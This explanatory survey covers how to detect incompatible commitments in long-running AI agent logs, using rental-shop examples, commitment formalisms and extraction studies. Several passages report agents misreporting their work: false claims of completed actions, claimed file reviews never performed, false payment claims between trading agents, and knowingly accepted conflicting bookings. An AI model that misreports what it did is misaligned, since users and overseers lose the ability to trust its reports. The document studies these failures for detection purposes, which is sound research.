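# Detecting Mutually Incompatible Commitments in Long-Horizon AI Agent Trajectories

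## What commitments are and how they come to conflict

Detecting mutually incompatible commitments means finding, in the record of an AI agent's work, promises and goals that the agent cannot all fulfill. For example, an agent may book the same item for two customers, or delete a file as clutter when it needs that file to keep a promise it made last week. Researchers on multiagent systems (collections of autonomous programs that interact with one another and with people) have studied commitments since the 1990s. The subject has become more pressing now that language models run as agents for long periods, because these agents make promises in ordinary prose and often nothing checks new promises against earlier ones.

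Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The model writes text and picks the next step; the harness is the surrounding software that assembles what the model reads, runs the tools it calls and tracks state. A trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, any reasoning the harness logs, tool calls, their results and the agent's notes. Wang and colleagues count a task as long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions, however many steps that takes. Step counts can be misleading. In one run they examine, an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions, but the task failed because of the only two that changed anything outside the agent: renaming an account and sending a question to the wrong colleague.

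Commitments make up much of what carries over from one day to the next in a long task. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents run a simulated outdoor-equipment rental shop for 200 days and handle roughly 1,100 reservation requests. Each day began with a fresh model session, so the agent could learn what it had promised earlier only from the shop's records and its own notes.

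### The parts of a commitment

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p), and much later work builds on this definition. The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to make the discharge condition p true. The context group G is the group whose norms apply, and which the debtor and creditor can appeal to when they disagree.

In Singh's account, p is a condition in the world, not an action. An agent that owes Ana a working tent on Monday can provide any working tent, including a borrowed one. Reading two commitments side by side therefore seldom settles whether they conflict, because that depends on how many ways the agent has to meet each.

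Singh left time out for simplicity, and the 1999 form has no separate place for a condition that must hold before the debtor owes anything. Later work added both. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), in which the debtor undertakes to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) includes deadlines. In its running example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship within five time points of payment if the customer pays within ten time points of the quote. The commitment expires without a violation if the customer never pays, but the merchant violates it if the customer pays and the goods don't ship in time.

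*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines these pieces into one tuple for language-model agents, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The tuple means that debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ ends the debt first. Suppose a shop agent writes that it will keep a tent for a customer from Monday to Wednesday if the deposit arrives by Friday. The agent is the debtor, the customer is the creditor, the deposit is the condition, supplying a tent is the action, and Monday to Wednesday is the window.

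Günay and Yolum, in *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments*, distinguish a result that must hold at least once within an interval from one that must hold throughout it. Whether two commitments conflict often depends on which kind they require. Suppose a firm has one car. It can serve two customers who each need the car only briefly at some point between day 1 and day 5. It can't serve both a customer who needs the car throughout days 1 to 5 and another who needs it throughout days 3 to 7, because both need it on days 3 to 5.

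Promises and accepted tasks both fit the tuple directly. On Singh's account, an instruction succeeds by creating a commitment in the hearer, so an agent that accepts a user's task becomes a debtor with the user as creditor. Subgoals fit less well. An agent that decides on its own to free up disk space owes this to nobody, so the tuple can represent the subgoal only if the agent is both debtor and creditor. Singh would object, since one of the paper's starting assumptions is that social commitments do not reduce to commitments internal to an agent. The distinction matters in practice because an agent can abandon its own subgoal whenever it likes but cannot release itself from what it owes Ana. But a subgoal uses up tents, hours and disk space just as a promise does, so anyone checking whether an agent can do everything it has taken on has to count both. If the agent cannot do everything, the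 creditor matters again in deciding what to drop.

### When no course of action fulfils them all

Let C be a set of commitments, s the present state of the world, and Π(s) the courses of action open to the agent from s. The set C is incompatible in s if every course of action π in Π(s) leaves at least one commitment in C unfulfilled. Which commitment goes unfulfilled may depend on the course of action. For example, the agent may be able to keep its commitment to Ana or its commitment to Ben, but not both.

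Incompatibility is close to the negation of feasibility, as Günay and Yolum define it in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*. A set of commitments is feasible at a given moment if there is a possible future in which the debtors have fulfilled all of them. If a set is infeasible, the commitments as they stand will not all be fulfilled. Feasibility is a weaker finding, since fulfilling every commitment may depend on a customer returning a tent on time or a courier arriving early. Anyone building a detector therefore has to decide how much luck to allow. A test that flags only infeasible sets raises few false alarms but passes schedules that will probably fail. Requiring a safety margin catches more of those schedules but raises more false alarms.

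Moral dilemmas have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes them as cases in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do each, but cannot do both. Statements of the two duties contradict each other only when combined with further principles, for instance that "ought" implies "can" together with the rule that whoever ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer's duties of confidentiality and of candour to the court pass this test because in some possible world clients never commit perjury, but a lawyer whose client has just committed perjury still cannot fulfil both. Searching an agent's log for contradictory sentences will therefore miss most conflicts.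 The promises to Ana and to Ben, for example, are incompatible only given a further fact, such as how many tents the shop has.

The definition depends on what the agent can do, so a conflict can disappear when the agent's options change, even if its promises stay the same. In one of the runs that Huang and colleagues analysed, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol found that a returning cookware set would still be in cleaning when a customer came for it. The shop had the cash for another set but had reached a fixed limit on the capital it could tie up in equipment. The agent sold a worn mat, waited a day for the capital to become available, and bought the cookware. The order arrived two days later than estimated but still in time for the pickup. A slower courier would have ruled out this solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, facing two bookings for one tent, compared the price of a second tent with the cost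 of early cancellation and chose to cancel. By the definition, the two bookings were compatible as long as the agent could buy the second tent, but it judged that keeping both was not worth the money. A detector's user has to decide whether an option available only at a bad price counts as possible, and therefore whether the detector should flag such a case.

Delegation can also restore feasibility, within limits that Günay and Yolum describe. A professor who owes a lecture and a conference talk at the same hour can pass the lecture to a teaching assistant. This works only if the assistant is able to teach it and is free at that hour, because otherwise the conflict just passes to the assistant.

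### Two tents and three customers

Suppose an agent runs a rental shop with two identical tents. It promises one to Ana for days 1 to 3, one to Cleo for days 2 to 4, and one to Ben for days 3 to 5.

| Day | Customers who need a tent | Tents needed | Tents available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Ana, Cleo | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Ana, Cleo, Ben | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Cleo, Ben | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Ben | 1 | 2 |

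The agent can serve any two of Ana, Ben and Cleo, but not all three, because day 3 would then need three tents. A program that compares each new booking with each earlier one finds no conflict. The three bookings form a minimal conflict set, meaning an incompatible set that becomes compatible if any one member is removed.

With k identical units, a conflict over those units alone involves at least k + 1 bookings, so checking pairs is reliable only for a shop that owns one of everything. Günay and Yolum's first paper on the subject defined conflict for pairs and left larger groups to future work. Checking every group is impractical because forty open commitments make 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and about a trillion groups altogether. In a case this simple, the agent can instead count the bookings that cover each day. If no count exceeds k, it can give out tents in order of start date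 and every customer keeps the same tent throughout. Trips that need a tent, a stove and an hour of staff time together require solvers from constraint programming and logic.

In this example, whether the commitments conflict also depends on operating details. The conflict disappears if a third tent is delivered by day 3, or if Ben agrees to start on day 4, when Ana's tent is back. But if each tent needs a full day of cleaning between hires, Ana's tent is not ready until day 5, and starting Ben's hire on day 4 no longer resolves the conflict. Huang and colleagues include a similar rule in their shop, where returned equipment enters a cleaning queue and leaves it the next day at the earliest.

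### Five ways to conflict

Two commitments can require contradictory outcomes. For example, an agent might assure a manager that a price list will stay confidential until Friday and assure a customer that it will be on the website on Wednesday. Under Günay and Yolum's formal test, two commitments conflict if the content of one implies a proposition, the content of the other implies its negation, and the conditions of both can hold at the same time. The implication may depend on a fact that neither commitment mentions. In their example of a conference with blind review, one commitment is to assign reviewers to papers and another is never to look at the authors' names. These conflict because assigning a reviewer requires knowing who wrote the paper.

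Other commitments conflict only because of their timing. The professor's lecture and conference talk are both reasonable duties, and nobody writing the job description could have known that they would be scheduled for the same hour. Günay and Yolum conclude that it would be irrational to remove either duty in advance, and that checking for such conflicts has to happen while the agents are working.

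Commitments that share a resource can conflict even when their contents are compatible. A reviewer who receives five papers but has time for only three cannot review them all, although no two of the papers conflict with each other. Any four of the papers form a minimal conflict set, so there are five such sets, and the reviewer must drop two papers to resolve them all.

An action taken for one commitment can undo something that another commitment needs. Suppose an agent has promised to send a colleague last month's figures on Friday. On Thursday it adopts the subgoal of clearing out old files and deletes the spreadsheet with the figures. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) treats this kind of interference as a distinct problem. Unlike in the shortage of tents, order matters here, because the agent could have met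 both commitments if it had sent the figures before clearing out the files.

Finally, a promise may break a standing rule. Günay and Yolum represent such rules as commitments too, so one check can cover both promises and rules. For example, a programme committee member must review the papers that the chair assigns and must not review a colleague's paper. These duties conflict only when the chair assigns a colleague's paper, and limiting the first duty to papers by non-colleagues removes the conflict. Rewording can't resolve every conflict, though. A committee member who may never see authors' names can't also have the job of assigning reviewers, because that job requires seeing them.

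### Certain conflicts, possible conflicts and the moment of discovery

The definition of incompatibility covers only conflicts that are certain, in which every course of action fails someone. In the case of the deleted spreadsheet, the conflict was at first only possible. On Thursday morning the agent could still have kept both commitments, but it took a different course. The right response to a warning that morning would have been to change the order of the work. After the deletion, if no copy of the file exists, the agent can't keep its promise and reordering the work no longer helps.

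Whether a possible conflict becomes certain may also depend on what other people do. In an example from Günay and Yolum's earlier paper, Charlie, a car-rental agent, has one car. On day 1 he offers it to Sally for days 4 to 7, provided that she pays between days 1 and 3. The same day, he offers it to Linus for days 6 and 7, provided that Linus uses a promotional ticket between days 1 and 5. The two offers already form what Günay and Yolum call a conditional conflict, which would disappear if either customer let the offer lapse. Sally pays on day 2 and takes the car on day 3. Linus uses the ticket on day 4, and from then on Charlie is certain to break one of the two commitments. A program that tracks each commitment separately detects no problem until day 6, when Linus does not get the car. A program that compares them can detect the possible breach on day 1 and the certain breach on day 4.

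Finding a conflict early is useful because the remedies run out over time. In Huang and colleagues' shop, compensation for a cancelled booking rises as the pickup date approaches, and a customer takes a day to answer a proposed change. *Coco* (Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) addresses the separate question of what an agent should do once it has found a conflict.

Existing commitments can come into conflict without the agent making a new one. Suppose an agent has promised two reports by Friday evening, and each takes a day to write. On Thursday morning it still has time for both, but if it spends Thursday on something else, it can finish only one. Damage to a tent can likewise make the bookings that depend on it incompatible, and the agent may not find out until someone unpacks the tent and sees the torn groundsheet.

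Perhaps more often, the agent has the evidence from the start and does not use it. GPT 6.1 Sol, the most profitable of the seven models in Huang and colleagues' test, looked up an existing booking for its only long-runtime lantern, then accepted another with overlapping dates and described it as supportable. The second customer collected the lantern first, and the earlier booking was cancelled after a failed renegotiation. The dates alone were enough to show the conflict, without any forecast of returns or cleaning times. The shop's software did not catch it because it records confirmed bookings without checking future capacity.

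Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in agent failures generally. In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, the original fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures support checking trajectories for problems before they surface, but they are only indirect evidence about commitments. The language models that annotated the runs did not look for conflicting promises, and most of the runs were question-answering tasks, many only about ten steps long.

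### Failures that look similar

Conflicting instructions are the most closely related problem, and researchers usually resolve them by ranking the sources, so that an operator's rule outranks a user's request. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach does not suit promises. Once an agent has told Alice that it will book a room, a colleague who says not to book it is trying to release the agent from an obligation to Alice, and seniority does not by itself give the colleague that power. A ranking can settle which of two instructions to follow and leave the agent with no further obligation. When two promises conflict, the agent may have good reasons to keep one, but it still owes the other person something, at least an explanation. Either problem can also occur without the other. An agent that refuses one of two contradictory instructions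 has made no incompatible commitments. If three people each ask for a tent and the agent says yes to all of them when it has only two, its commitments are incompatible even though the requests do not contradict each other.

Some promises are impossible to keep even without a conflicting commitment. Tang and colleagues' standard example is a chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow although it runs only when the user writes to it. Such a promise is a minimal conflict set with one member, so dropping other commitments would not help.

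An agent can also forget a promise that it could have kept. Wei and colleagues tested agents in a scripted office chat with no stated policy on cancellations. When nobody cancelled anything, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B failed to carry out 64% of its promises, while two other small models failed on 8%. Part of the difference came from one type of task whose request left out the text that the agent was supposed to post. The number of unkept promises is therefore a poor measure of incompatibility, because many of them may not have conflicted with any other commitment.

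Deliberate breach is a separate case. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into simple economic games in which each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, although it was always available. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves. The researchers expect that models would break their own promises too, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

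The outcome alone doesn't distinguish these failures, because in each one a creditor doesn't get what was promised. They differ in which courses of action were open to the agent when it made the commitment and afterwards. The causes can also combine. For example, an agent that has forgotten Ana's and Cleo's bookings will accept Ben's. Forgetting explains why it made the third promise, but the three promises are still incompatible.

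## Finding commitments in what an agent says and does

Before a program can check an agent's commitments against each other, it needs a list of them that records whom each is owed to, what it covers, and its conditions and dates. Some tool calls supply these details almost directly. For example, a call that confirms a booking has the customer, item and dates as its arguments. Promises in messages, standing instructions and the agent's own plans take more interpretation.

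### Promises in messages

Researchers were detecting commitments in human email before language-model agents were common. *Smart To-Do* (2020) describes a neural network that flags sentences in which the sender promises to do something. About 86% of the sentences it flagged were commitments (its precision), and it flagged 84% of the commitments present (its recall). The three people who labelled the examples sometimes disagreed about what counts as a promise, and their agreement was 0.694 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

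Tang and colleagues wrote explicit rules for identifying commitments made by language-model agents. The rules apply to one turn at a time, where a turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and handing control back. A commitment counts if the agent undertakes, in its own words, to do something after the turn ends. The table applies these rules to a rental shop.

| Sentence in the agent's message | Commitment? | Reason |
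|---|---|---|
| "I'll write when the tent comes back." | Yes | An outside event triggers a later action |
| "My colleague will ring you tomorrow." | Yes | It promises someone else's action |
| "Once you send your dates, I'll check them." | Yes, but in a separate category | The user's next message triggers it |
| "Let me look up the price," before a lookup in the same turn | No | The action happens within the turn |
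| "I can arrange deliveries." | No | It describes an ability |
| "You could borrow a stove." | No | It is advice |
| "I'll pay on Monday," in an email drafted for a customer | No | It is the customer's promise |

Offers belong in the same separate category as promises that wait for the user's next message. Tang and colleagues leave this category out of their main results because the agent will certainly be running when the user replies. A conflict detector must include this category, since two customers may both accept offers of the same car.

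### The *Empty Commitments* checker

Tang and colleagues built their checker to find promises that the agent cannot keep, which they call empty commitments. A language model, the detector, first receives the user's message and the agent's full turn, including tool calls and results. For each commitment, it returns the exact words, the action, who will perform it, the type of trigger, any time expression, the capabilities required and a confidence score. The detector does not receive a list of the agent's tools, so it extracts the same promises whether or not the agent could keep them.

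Fixed rules then compare the capabilities a promise requires with those the agent has. Acting later requires a scheduler, and remembering something in a later conversation requires stored memory. A promise that a person will act requires a way to pass the task to that person, such as a support ticket. If the agent lacks a required capability, the promise is empty. A language model decides whether a promise is empty only when the capability is not on the list or the detector's confidence is below 0.5.

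If the agent has the right tool, the rules check whether it called that tool in the same turn. A promise without that call is *unanchored*, meaning the agent could keep it but has set nothing up to do so. The check does not compare the call's arguments with the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day passes.

Finally, a separate language-model judge, which is given the tool list, answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply: whether it reports a completed action that no tool call performed, declines the request, tells the user how to get the result themselves, completes the task, and mainly asks a question. A reply of "Reminder set" with no matching call is a *false action claim*. Tang and colleagues count empty commitments, unanchored promises and false action claims as failures.

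The test of the checker used 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery and remembering things for next time. There were five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, and the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system. Each setup had two versions, one with a description of what the model could do between messages. With two personas, a general assistant and a utility company's support agent, this made 20 conditions. Four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 responses.

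When set up as general assistants with no tools and no information about their limits, the open models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7%. Adding a scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%. With no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it told users it could not do what they asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own.

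The 45.9% figure depends heavily on the choice of requests. Tang and colleagues wrote templates for just over half of them. Without tools, the open models failed on 51.7% of these templated requests, compared with 26.2% of requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support.

Telling the open models their limits cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite each reply the checker flagged cut the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, but did not add the missing tool calls.

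Unanchored promises leave no entry in a calendar or booking system, so a program that looks for conflicts only in the calendar would miss them. When the open models had a scheduler, 7.6% of their promises that needed a tool call were unanchored, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%.

### How much the detector misses

Two people labelled 300 of the responses, producing 400 labels in total. On the responses that both labelled, they agreed almost completely about the outcome (kappa 0.94). The checker's outcome matched theirs in 77% of cases (kappa 0.70). It caught 92% of the failures they marked, but 31% of its failure labels were wrong, typically because it treated a refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Even after discounting every false alarm, Tang and colleagues estimate that the open models' failure rate without tools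 was at least 31.5%.

The detector found a commitment in only 69% of the responses in which the annotators found one. Missed commitments do little harm to the study because they can only lower the measured failure rate, but they are a bigger problem for finding conflicts, since a checker can find a conflict only if it has every commitment in the conflict set. If a detector finds each commitment independently with probability r, it finds all n commitments in a set with probability rⁿ. At r = 0.69, it would find all of them 48% of the time for a pair and 33% of the time for a set of three. These figures are rough because the 69% is for whole responses, not individual commitments, and because a detector that misses a promise may find it when the agent repeats it.

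Agreement with an outside dataset was much lower. Tang and colleagues ran the detector on 300 utterances, half of them labeled "commissive", from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The detector flagged 20% of the commissive utterances, and kappa was 0.10. They had expected this, because DailyDialog's label also covers accepting or declining offers and actions within the conversation. But a conflict detector has to detect acceptances, because an agent that answers "Sure" when a customer asks it to hold a tent has made a commitment.

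In ordinary chat the detector raised many false alarms. A human check of 49 sentences it had flagged as empty commitments in ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 confirmed only seven. Most of the flagged sentences were promises inside stories or emails that users had asked for, or announcements of what the reply was about to do. The detector would probably raise similar false alarms on an agent that drafts a lot of text for other people.

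### Tool calls, standing instructions and plans

Agents often make commitments without stating them. In Tang and colleagues' scheduler setup, most responses that called the scheduler contained no promise, because the model set the reminder and then reported having done so. For tool calls like these, a detector's builder can write one rule per tool. For example, a successful booking call creates a commitment to the named customer for the named dates.

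The arguments of a tool call are precise but may be wrong. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes cases where an agent picks the right tool but applies it to the wrong customer, file or other object. Suppose the shop has two customers called Ana, and the agent promises a tent to one but books it for the other. The log now contains two commitments, and a detector that merges them will lose the promise to the first Ana.

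An agent that accepts the standing instruction "send me the sales figures every Friday" takes on a new commitment each week, so the record has to include the repetition. It also has to show correctly who owes what to whom, since reversing the roles could turn a customer's duty to pay into the shop's. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) reports that early prompts often produced the correct parties in the wrong roles. The prompts had not explained that in a commitment the subject owes something to the object, whereas in a prohibition the object forbids the subject to do something.

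The agent's own subgoals appear in its plans and notes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a language model to extract planned steps from 5,851 real coding sessions. In a hand check of 171 extracted steps, 81% were in the agent's text. Most of the others were steps that the model had inferred from the description of a fix, or that came from a plan the agent was describing rather than proposing.

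Some agents also keep a task list that a program can read without a language model. In sessions with both a task list and prose plans, the two overlapped little (a score of 0.275, where 1 is full agreement). Agents tend to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and to write prose plans later about the next few edits. A detector has to read both sources to catch subgoals that appear in only one, but it will then record some subgoals twice.

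Plans are also weaker evidence of commitment than promises. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, judged by broad types of action such as reading or writing files. Agents don't owe anyone their planned steps, so a detector that treats each one as binding will report conflicts with plans the agent has already dropped.

### Resolving "Friday" and "the report"

To work out which date "Friday" means in a promise, the detector needs the right day to count from. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* (Wiebe, O'Hara and colleagues) gives rules for Spanish conversations about scheduling meetings. Some rules count from the day of the conversation, and others from a date the speakers have already mentioned. Suppose that on Monday 23 September one speaker suggests "next Monday", the 30th, and the other replies that Tuesday is better. Counting from the 30th gives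 1 October, whereas counting from the day of the conversation gives 24 September. Each rule also returns a certainty score. For most rules that count from a mentioned date, the score depends on how far back in the conversation that date came up.

Newer systems still make this mistake. The rule-based system in *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) sometimes counts from an article's publication date when the text is discussing another time. It also misreads some durations, such as "two days", as calendar dates. When GPT-4o was given time phrases that the researchers had already marked, it converted them more accurately than this system did.

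One remedy is to have a language model interpret the text and ordinary code do the arithmetic. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, trained a model to find each action and time phrase in a clinic note and link them, then used code to compute the date from the day of the visit. This method scored 0.997 out of 1 on pairs of action and date. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the dates itself, scored 0.96 on the actions alone but 0.53 on the pairs. The notes were synthetic, each with one known starting date, and today's models would probably narrow the gap. Separating the steps still makes errors easier to trace, because anyone can see whether the link or the arithmetic was wrong.

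Some dates depend on events that have not yet happened. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate time expressions into short programs. A detector could store "two days after the deposit arrives" as a program and compute the date once the deposit arrives.

The detector also has to work out which object a commitment refers to. If an agent promises to send "the report" and the folder holds four reports, the detector must find out which one the agent meant. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) tested agents on 400 developer chats that refer indirectly to an item on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The test included only chats with enough evidence to identify a single item. With a budget of ten tool calls, the best agent tested found the right item 67.0% of the time.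 If the detector links a promise to the wrong file, it will not raise an alarm when the agent deletes the one it promised to send.

The following invented log, from a shop with two tents, shows what a mistake in one record can do.

| Date in 2026 | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Thursday 1 October | The booking tool confirms two tents for Dana, 9 to 11 October |
| Monday 5 October | The booking tool confirms one tent for Ana, 16 to 18 October |
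| Tuesday 6 October | Cleo asks about the weekend of the 16th. The agent replies: "Friday is fine. I'll keep a tent for you until Sunday." |
| Wednesday 7 October | The booking tool confirms one tent for Ben, 16 to 18 October |

A complete record of the promise to Cleo would contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor and creditor | The shop's agent; Cleo | Sender and recipient |
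| Condition | None | Wording of the reply |
| Action and object | Supply one tent, either of the two | Reply and stock list |
| Time | Throughout 16 to 18 October | Cleo's question and the calendar |
| Release | Cleo may cancel | Cleo is the creditor |
| Evidence | The agent's exact words on 6 October | Log |

The result of the check depends on how the detector handles this one message.

| What the detector records for Cleo | Tents needed 9–11 October | Tents needed 16–18 October | Result |
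|---|---|---|---|
| One tent, 16 to 18 October | 2 | 3 | It finds the real conflict |
| Nothing, because it reads only tool calls | 2 | 2 | It misses the conflict |
| One tent, 9 to 11 October, counting from the date of the message | 3 | 2 | It misses the conflict and raises a false alarm a week earlier |

The wrong date does more damage than the missing record, because someone will try to fix a weekend that has no problem while three customers still expect two tents the following week.

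### From one turn to a whole trajectory

A detector that reads one turn at a time cannot tell whether a promise is new. Suppose the agent writes to Cleo again on 8 October that the tent will be ready on the 16th. If the detector records this as a second promise, it counts two tents for Cleo and would raise an alarm even without Ben's booking. It could merge promises that share a customer, an item and a date, but then it would miss a second tent if Cleo had asked for one.

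Amendments cause similar errors. If Cleo moves the trip to the following weekend, the new promise replaces the old one, and a detector that keeps both will keep reporting a conflict that no longer exists. In the office chats that Wei and colleagues scripted, somebody may cancel a promise many messages after the agent made it, and somebody else may then try to reinstate it, so the turn containing the promise doesn't show whether it still holds.

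Some commitments appear only in what the agent does. An agent that charges a customer's card for a tent is obliged to supply it, regardless of what it wrote. Subgoals can be just as hard to find. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the median plan had six steps and the median log had 59 actions, so many subgoals may never have appeared in a plan.

False claims that an action is done are particularly harmful, because a detector that accepts them will mark open commitments as closed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the tool records. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not opened every file. It claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, with rates from 9.8% for Grok 4.6 to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. The test was lenient,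 since a file counted as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it.

Checking an agent's log can often reveal that it did not do what it claimed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, though its log contained no call that would create one. But using a language model to check claims against the log is risky. On 99 claims that simple text matching could not settle, their model marked 67% as supported by the log, while a human reader marked 36% as supported.

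*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A language model extracted factual claims from the emails, and ordinary code checked them against the simulator's records. Most of the false claims were about past actions, and 137 of those were about payments. The agents could have checked all 137 in their bank ledger, and in 73% of cases they had read it within the previous simulated day. By the code's check, agents kept only about a third of 525 promises to send money or goods, so a detector should not assume that an agent has kept a promise just because its due date has passed.

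Li and colleagues ran the whole process with three different language models and examined 472 disagreements about which emails were misleading or otherwise improper. In 339 of them, one model had failed to extract a claim that another had found. The code gave conflicting verdicts on comparable claims in only two of the disagreements.

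## Tracking which commitments are still owed

An agent no longer has to keep some of the promises it has made. In the shop with two tents, the promises to Ana, Cleo and Ben for 16 to 18 October conflict only while all three are open. If Cleo cancels her trip, the shop can serve the other two. A detector that misses her message will keep reporting a conflict, and someone may cancel Ben's booking to resolve it. The opposite mistake is usually worse. If the detector marks Cleo's promise as closed while she still expects a tent, it reports no conflict, and three customers arrive for two tents.

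### The life of a commitment

*Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (Costantini, 2014) lists six things agents can do with a commitment: create, discharge, cancel, release, delegate or assign it. King and colleagues add events for a condition coming true and for a deadline passing. A commitment machine is the set of rules that turns such events into states. The table applies these events to Cleo's tent.

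| Event | Example | State afterwards | Does the shop need a tent for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The agent offers Cleo a tent if her deposit arrives by Friday | Conditional | Perhaps |
| Detach | The deposit arrives on Thursday | Active | Yes |
| Expire | Friday passes without a deposit | Expired | No |
| Discharge | Cleo has the tent for the whole weekend | Fulfilled | No |
| Violate | Cleo arrives and there is no tent | Violated | No, but it may owe a refund |
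| Cancel | The agent tells Cleo that it is backing out | Cancelled | No, but it may owe compensation |
| Release | Cleo says she no longer wants the tent | Released | No |
| Delegate | Another shop takes over the booking | Active, new debtor | Not from its own stock |
| Assign | Cleo passes the booking to her brother | Active, new creditor | Yes |

In this vocabulary, the debtor cancels a commitment and the creditor releases the debtor from it, although people in a chat say "cancel" for both. A detector should count conditional promises when checking for possible conflicts but not when checking for definite ones.

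One way to compute the current state is the event calculus, a logic for working out what holds after a series of events. Yolum and Singh applied it to commitments in 2002. In simplified form, its central rule is:

owed(c, t) if an event e happened at some time t₁ < t, e started c, and no event between t₁ and t ended c.

A program that follows this rule stores the events and works out the status from them when needed. This helps when evidence arrives late. If a record arrives on 9 October showing that Cleo's deposit came in on the 7th, the program adds that event and runs the rule again. A program that only overwrites a status field keeps no record of the events that led to the current status.

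The result depends on which events the program has access to. In an example from King and colleagues, a customer pays an escrow service instead of the merchant. The customer concludes that the merchant now owes the goods, while the merchant has seen no payment and considers the commitment still conditional. Their method adds messages that forward such events to whoever would otherwise miss them. A detector that reads only the merchant's log would also miss the payment. In Costantini's design, a central agent avoids this problem by observing every message and recording the state of every commitment, but this works only if all the messages pass through one system.

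Checking whether an agent has fulfilled a commitment requires evidence of what it did. *GenCoord (2026)* has language-model agents agree on a division of work, then checks fulfilment against the record of their actions. For example, one agent may owe a crafting step only if another delivers planks. Agents can fulfil their commitments and still fail the task, because they may have agreed on the wrong division of work.

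### Who can release a promise

The event-calculus rule leaves open which events end a commitment. "Don't bother" should end a promise to Alice if Alice says it, but not if just any colleague does. Wei and colleagues call the power to release a commitment standing, and define the set of people who have it over a commitment c as

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c},

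where y is the creditor and π is the operator's policy. Someone can therefore have standing over one promise and not over the next. Alice's manager lacks it unless Alice or the policy grants it, while a junior colleague has it if Alice said that he should decide.

The test of whether agents respect standing uses scripted conversations in a company chat. For example, Alice asks the agent to book a room called Maple once an agenda is final, and the agent makes the same promise in every version. Someone later tries to call off the booking. Either one or twenty messages after that, an automated notice says the agenda is final, and the test records whether the agent books the room. If the agent writes to Alice, she answers truthfully.

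There were fifteen versions of what happens in between:

| Who speaks | What they say | Versions | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing about the promise | 1 | Carry it out |
| The creditor | Calls it off, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it |
| A colleague whom the creditor named to decide | Calls it off, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it and tell the creditor |
| The creditor's manager | Calls it off, directly or with a hint | 2 | Carry it out |
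| Another colleague | Calls it off, directly or with a hint | 2 | Carry it out |
| A bot | Calls it off directly | 1 | Carry it out |
| The manager or another colleague | Reports that the creditor called it off | 2 | Ask the creditor |
| Another colleague, after the creditor called it off | Says to go ahead after all | 1 | Drop it |
| Another colleague | Says the action is impossible, truly or falsely | 2 | Check the claim |

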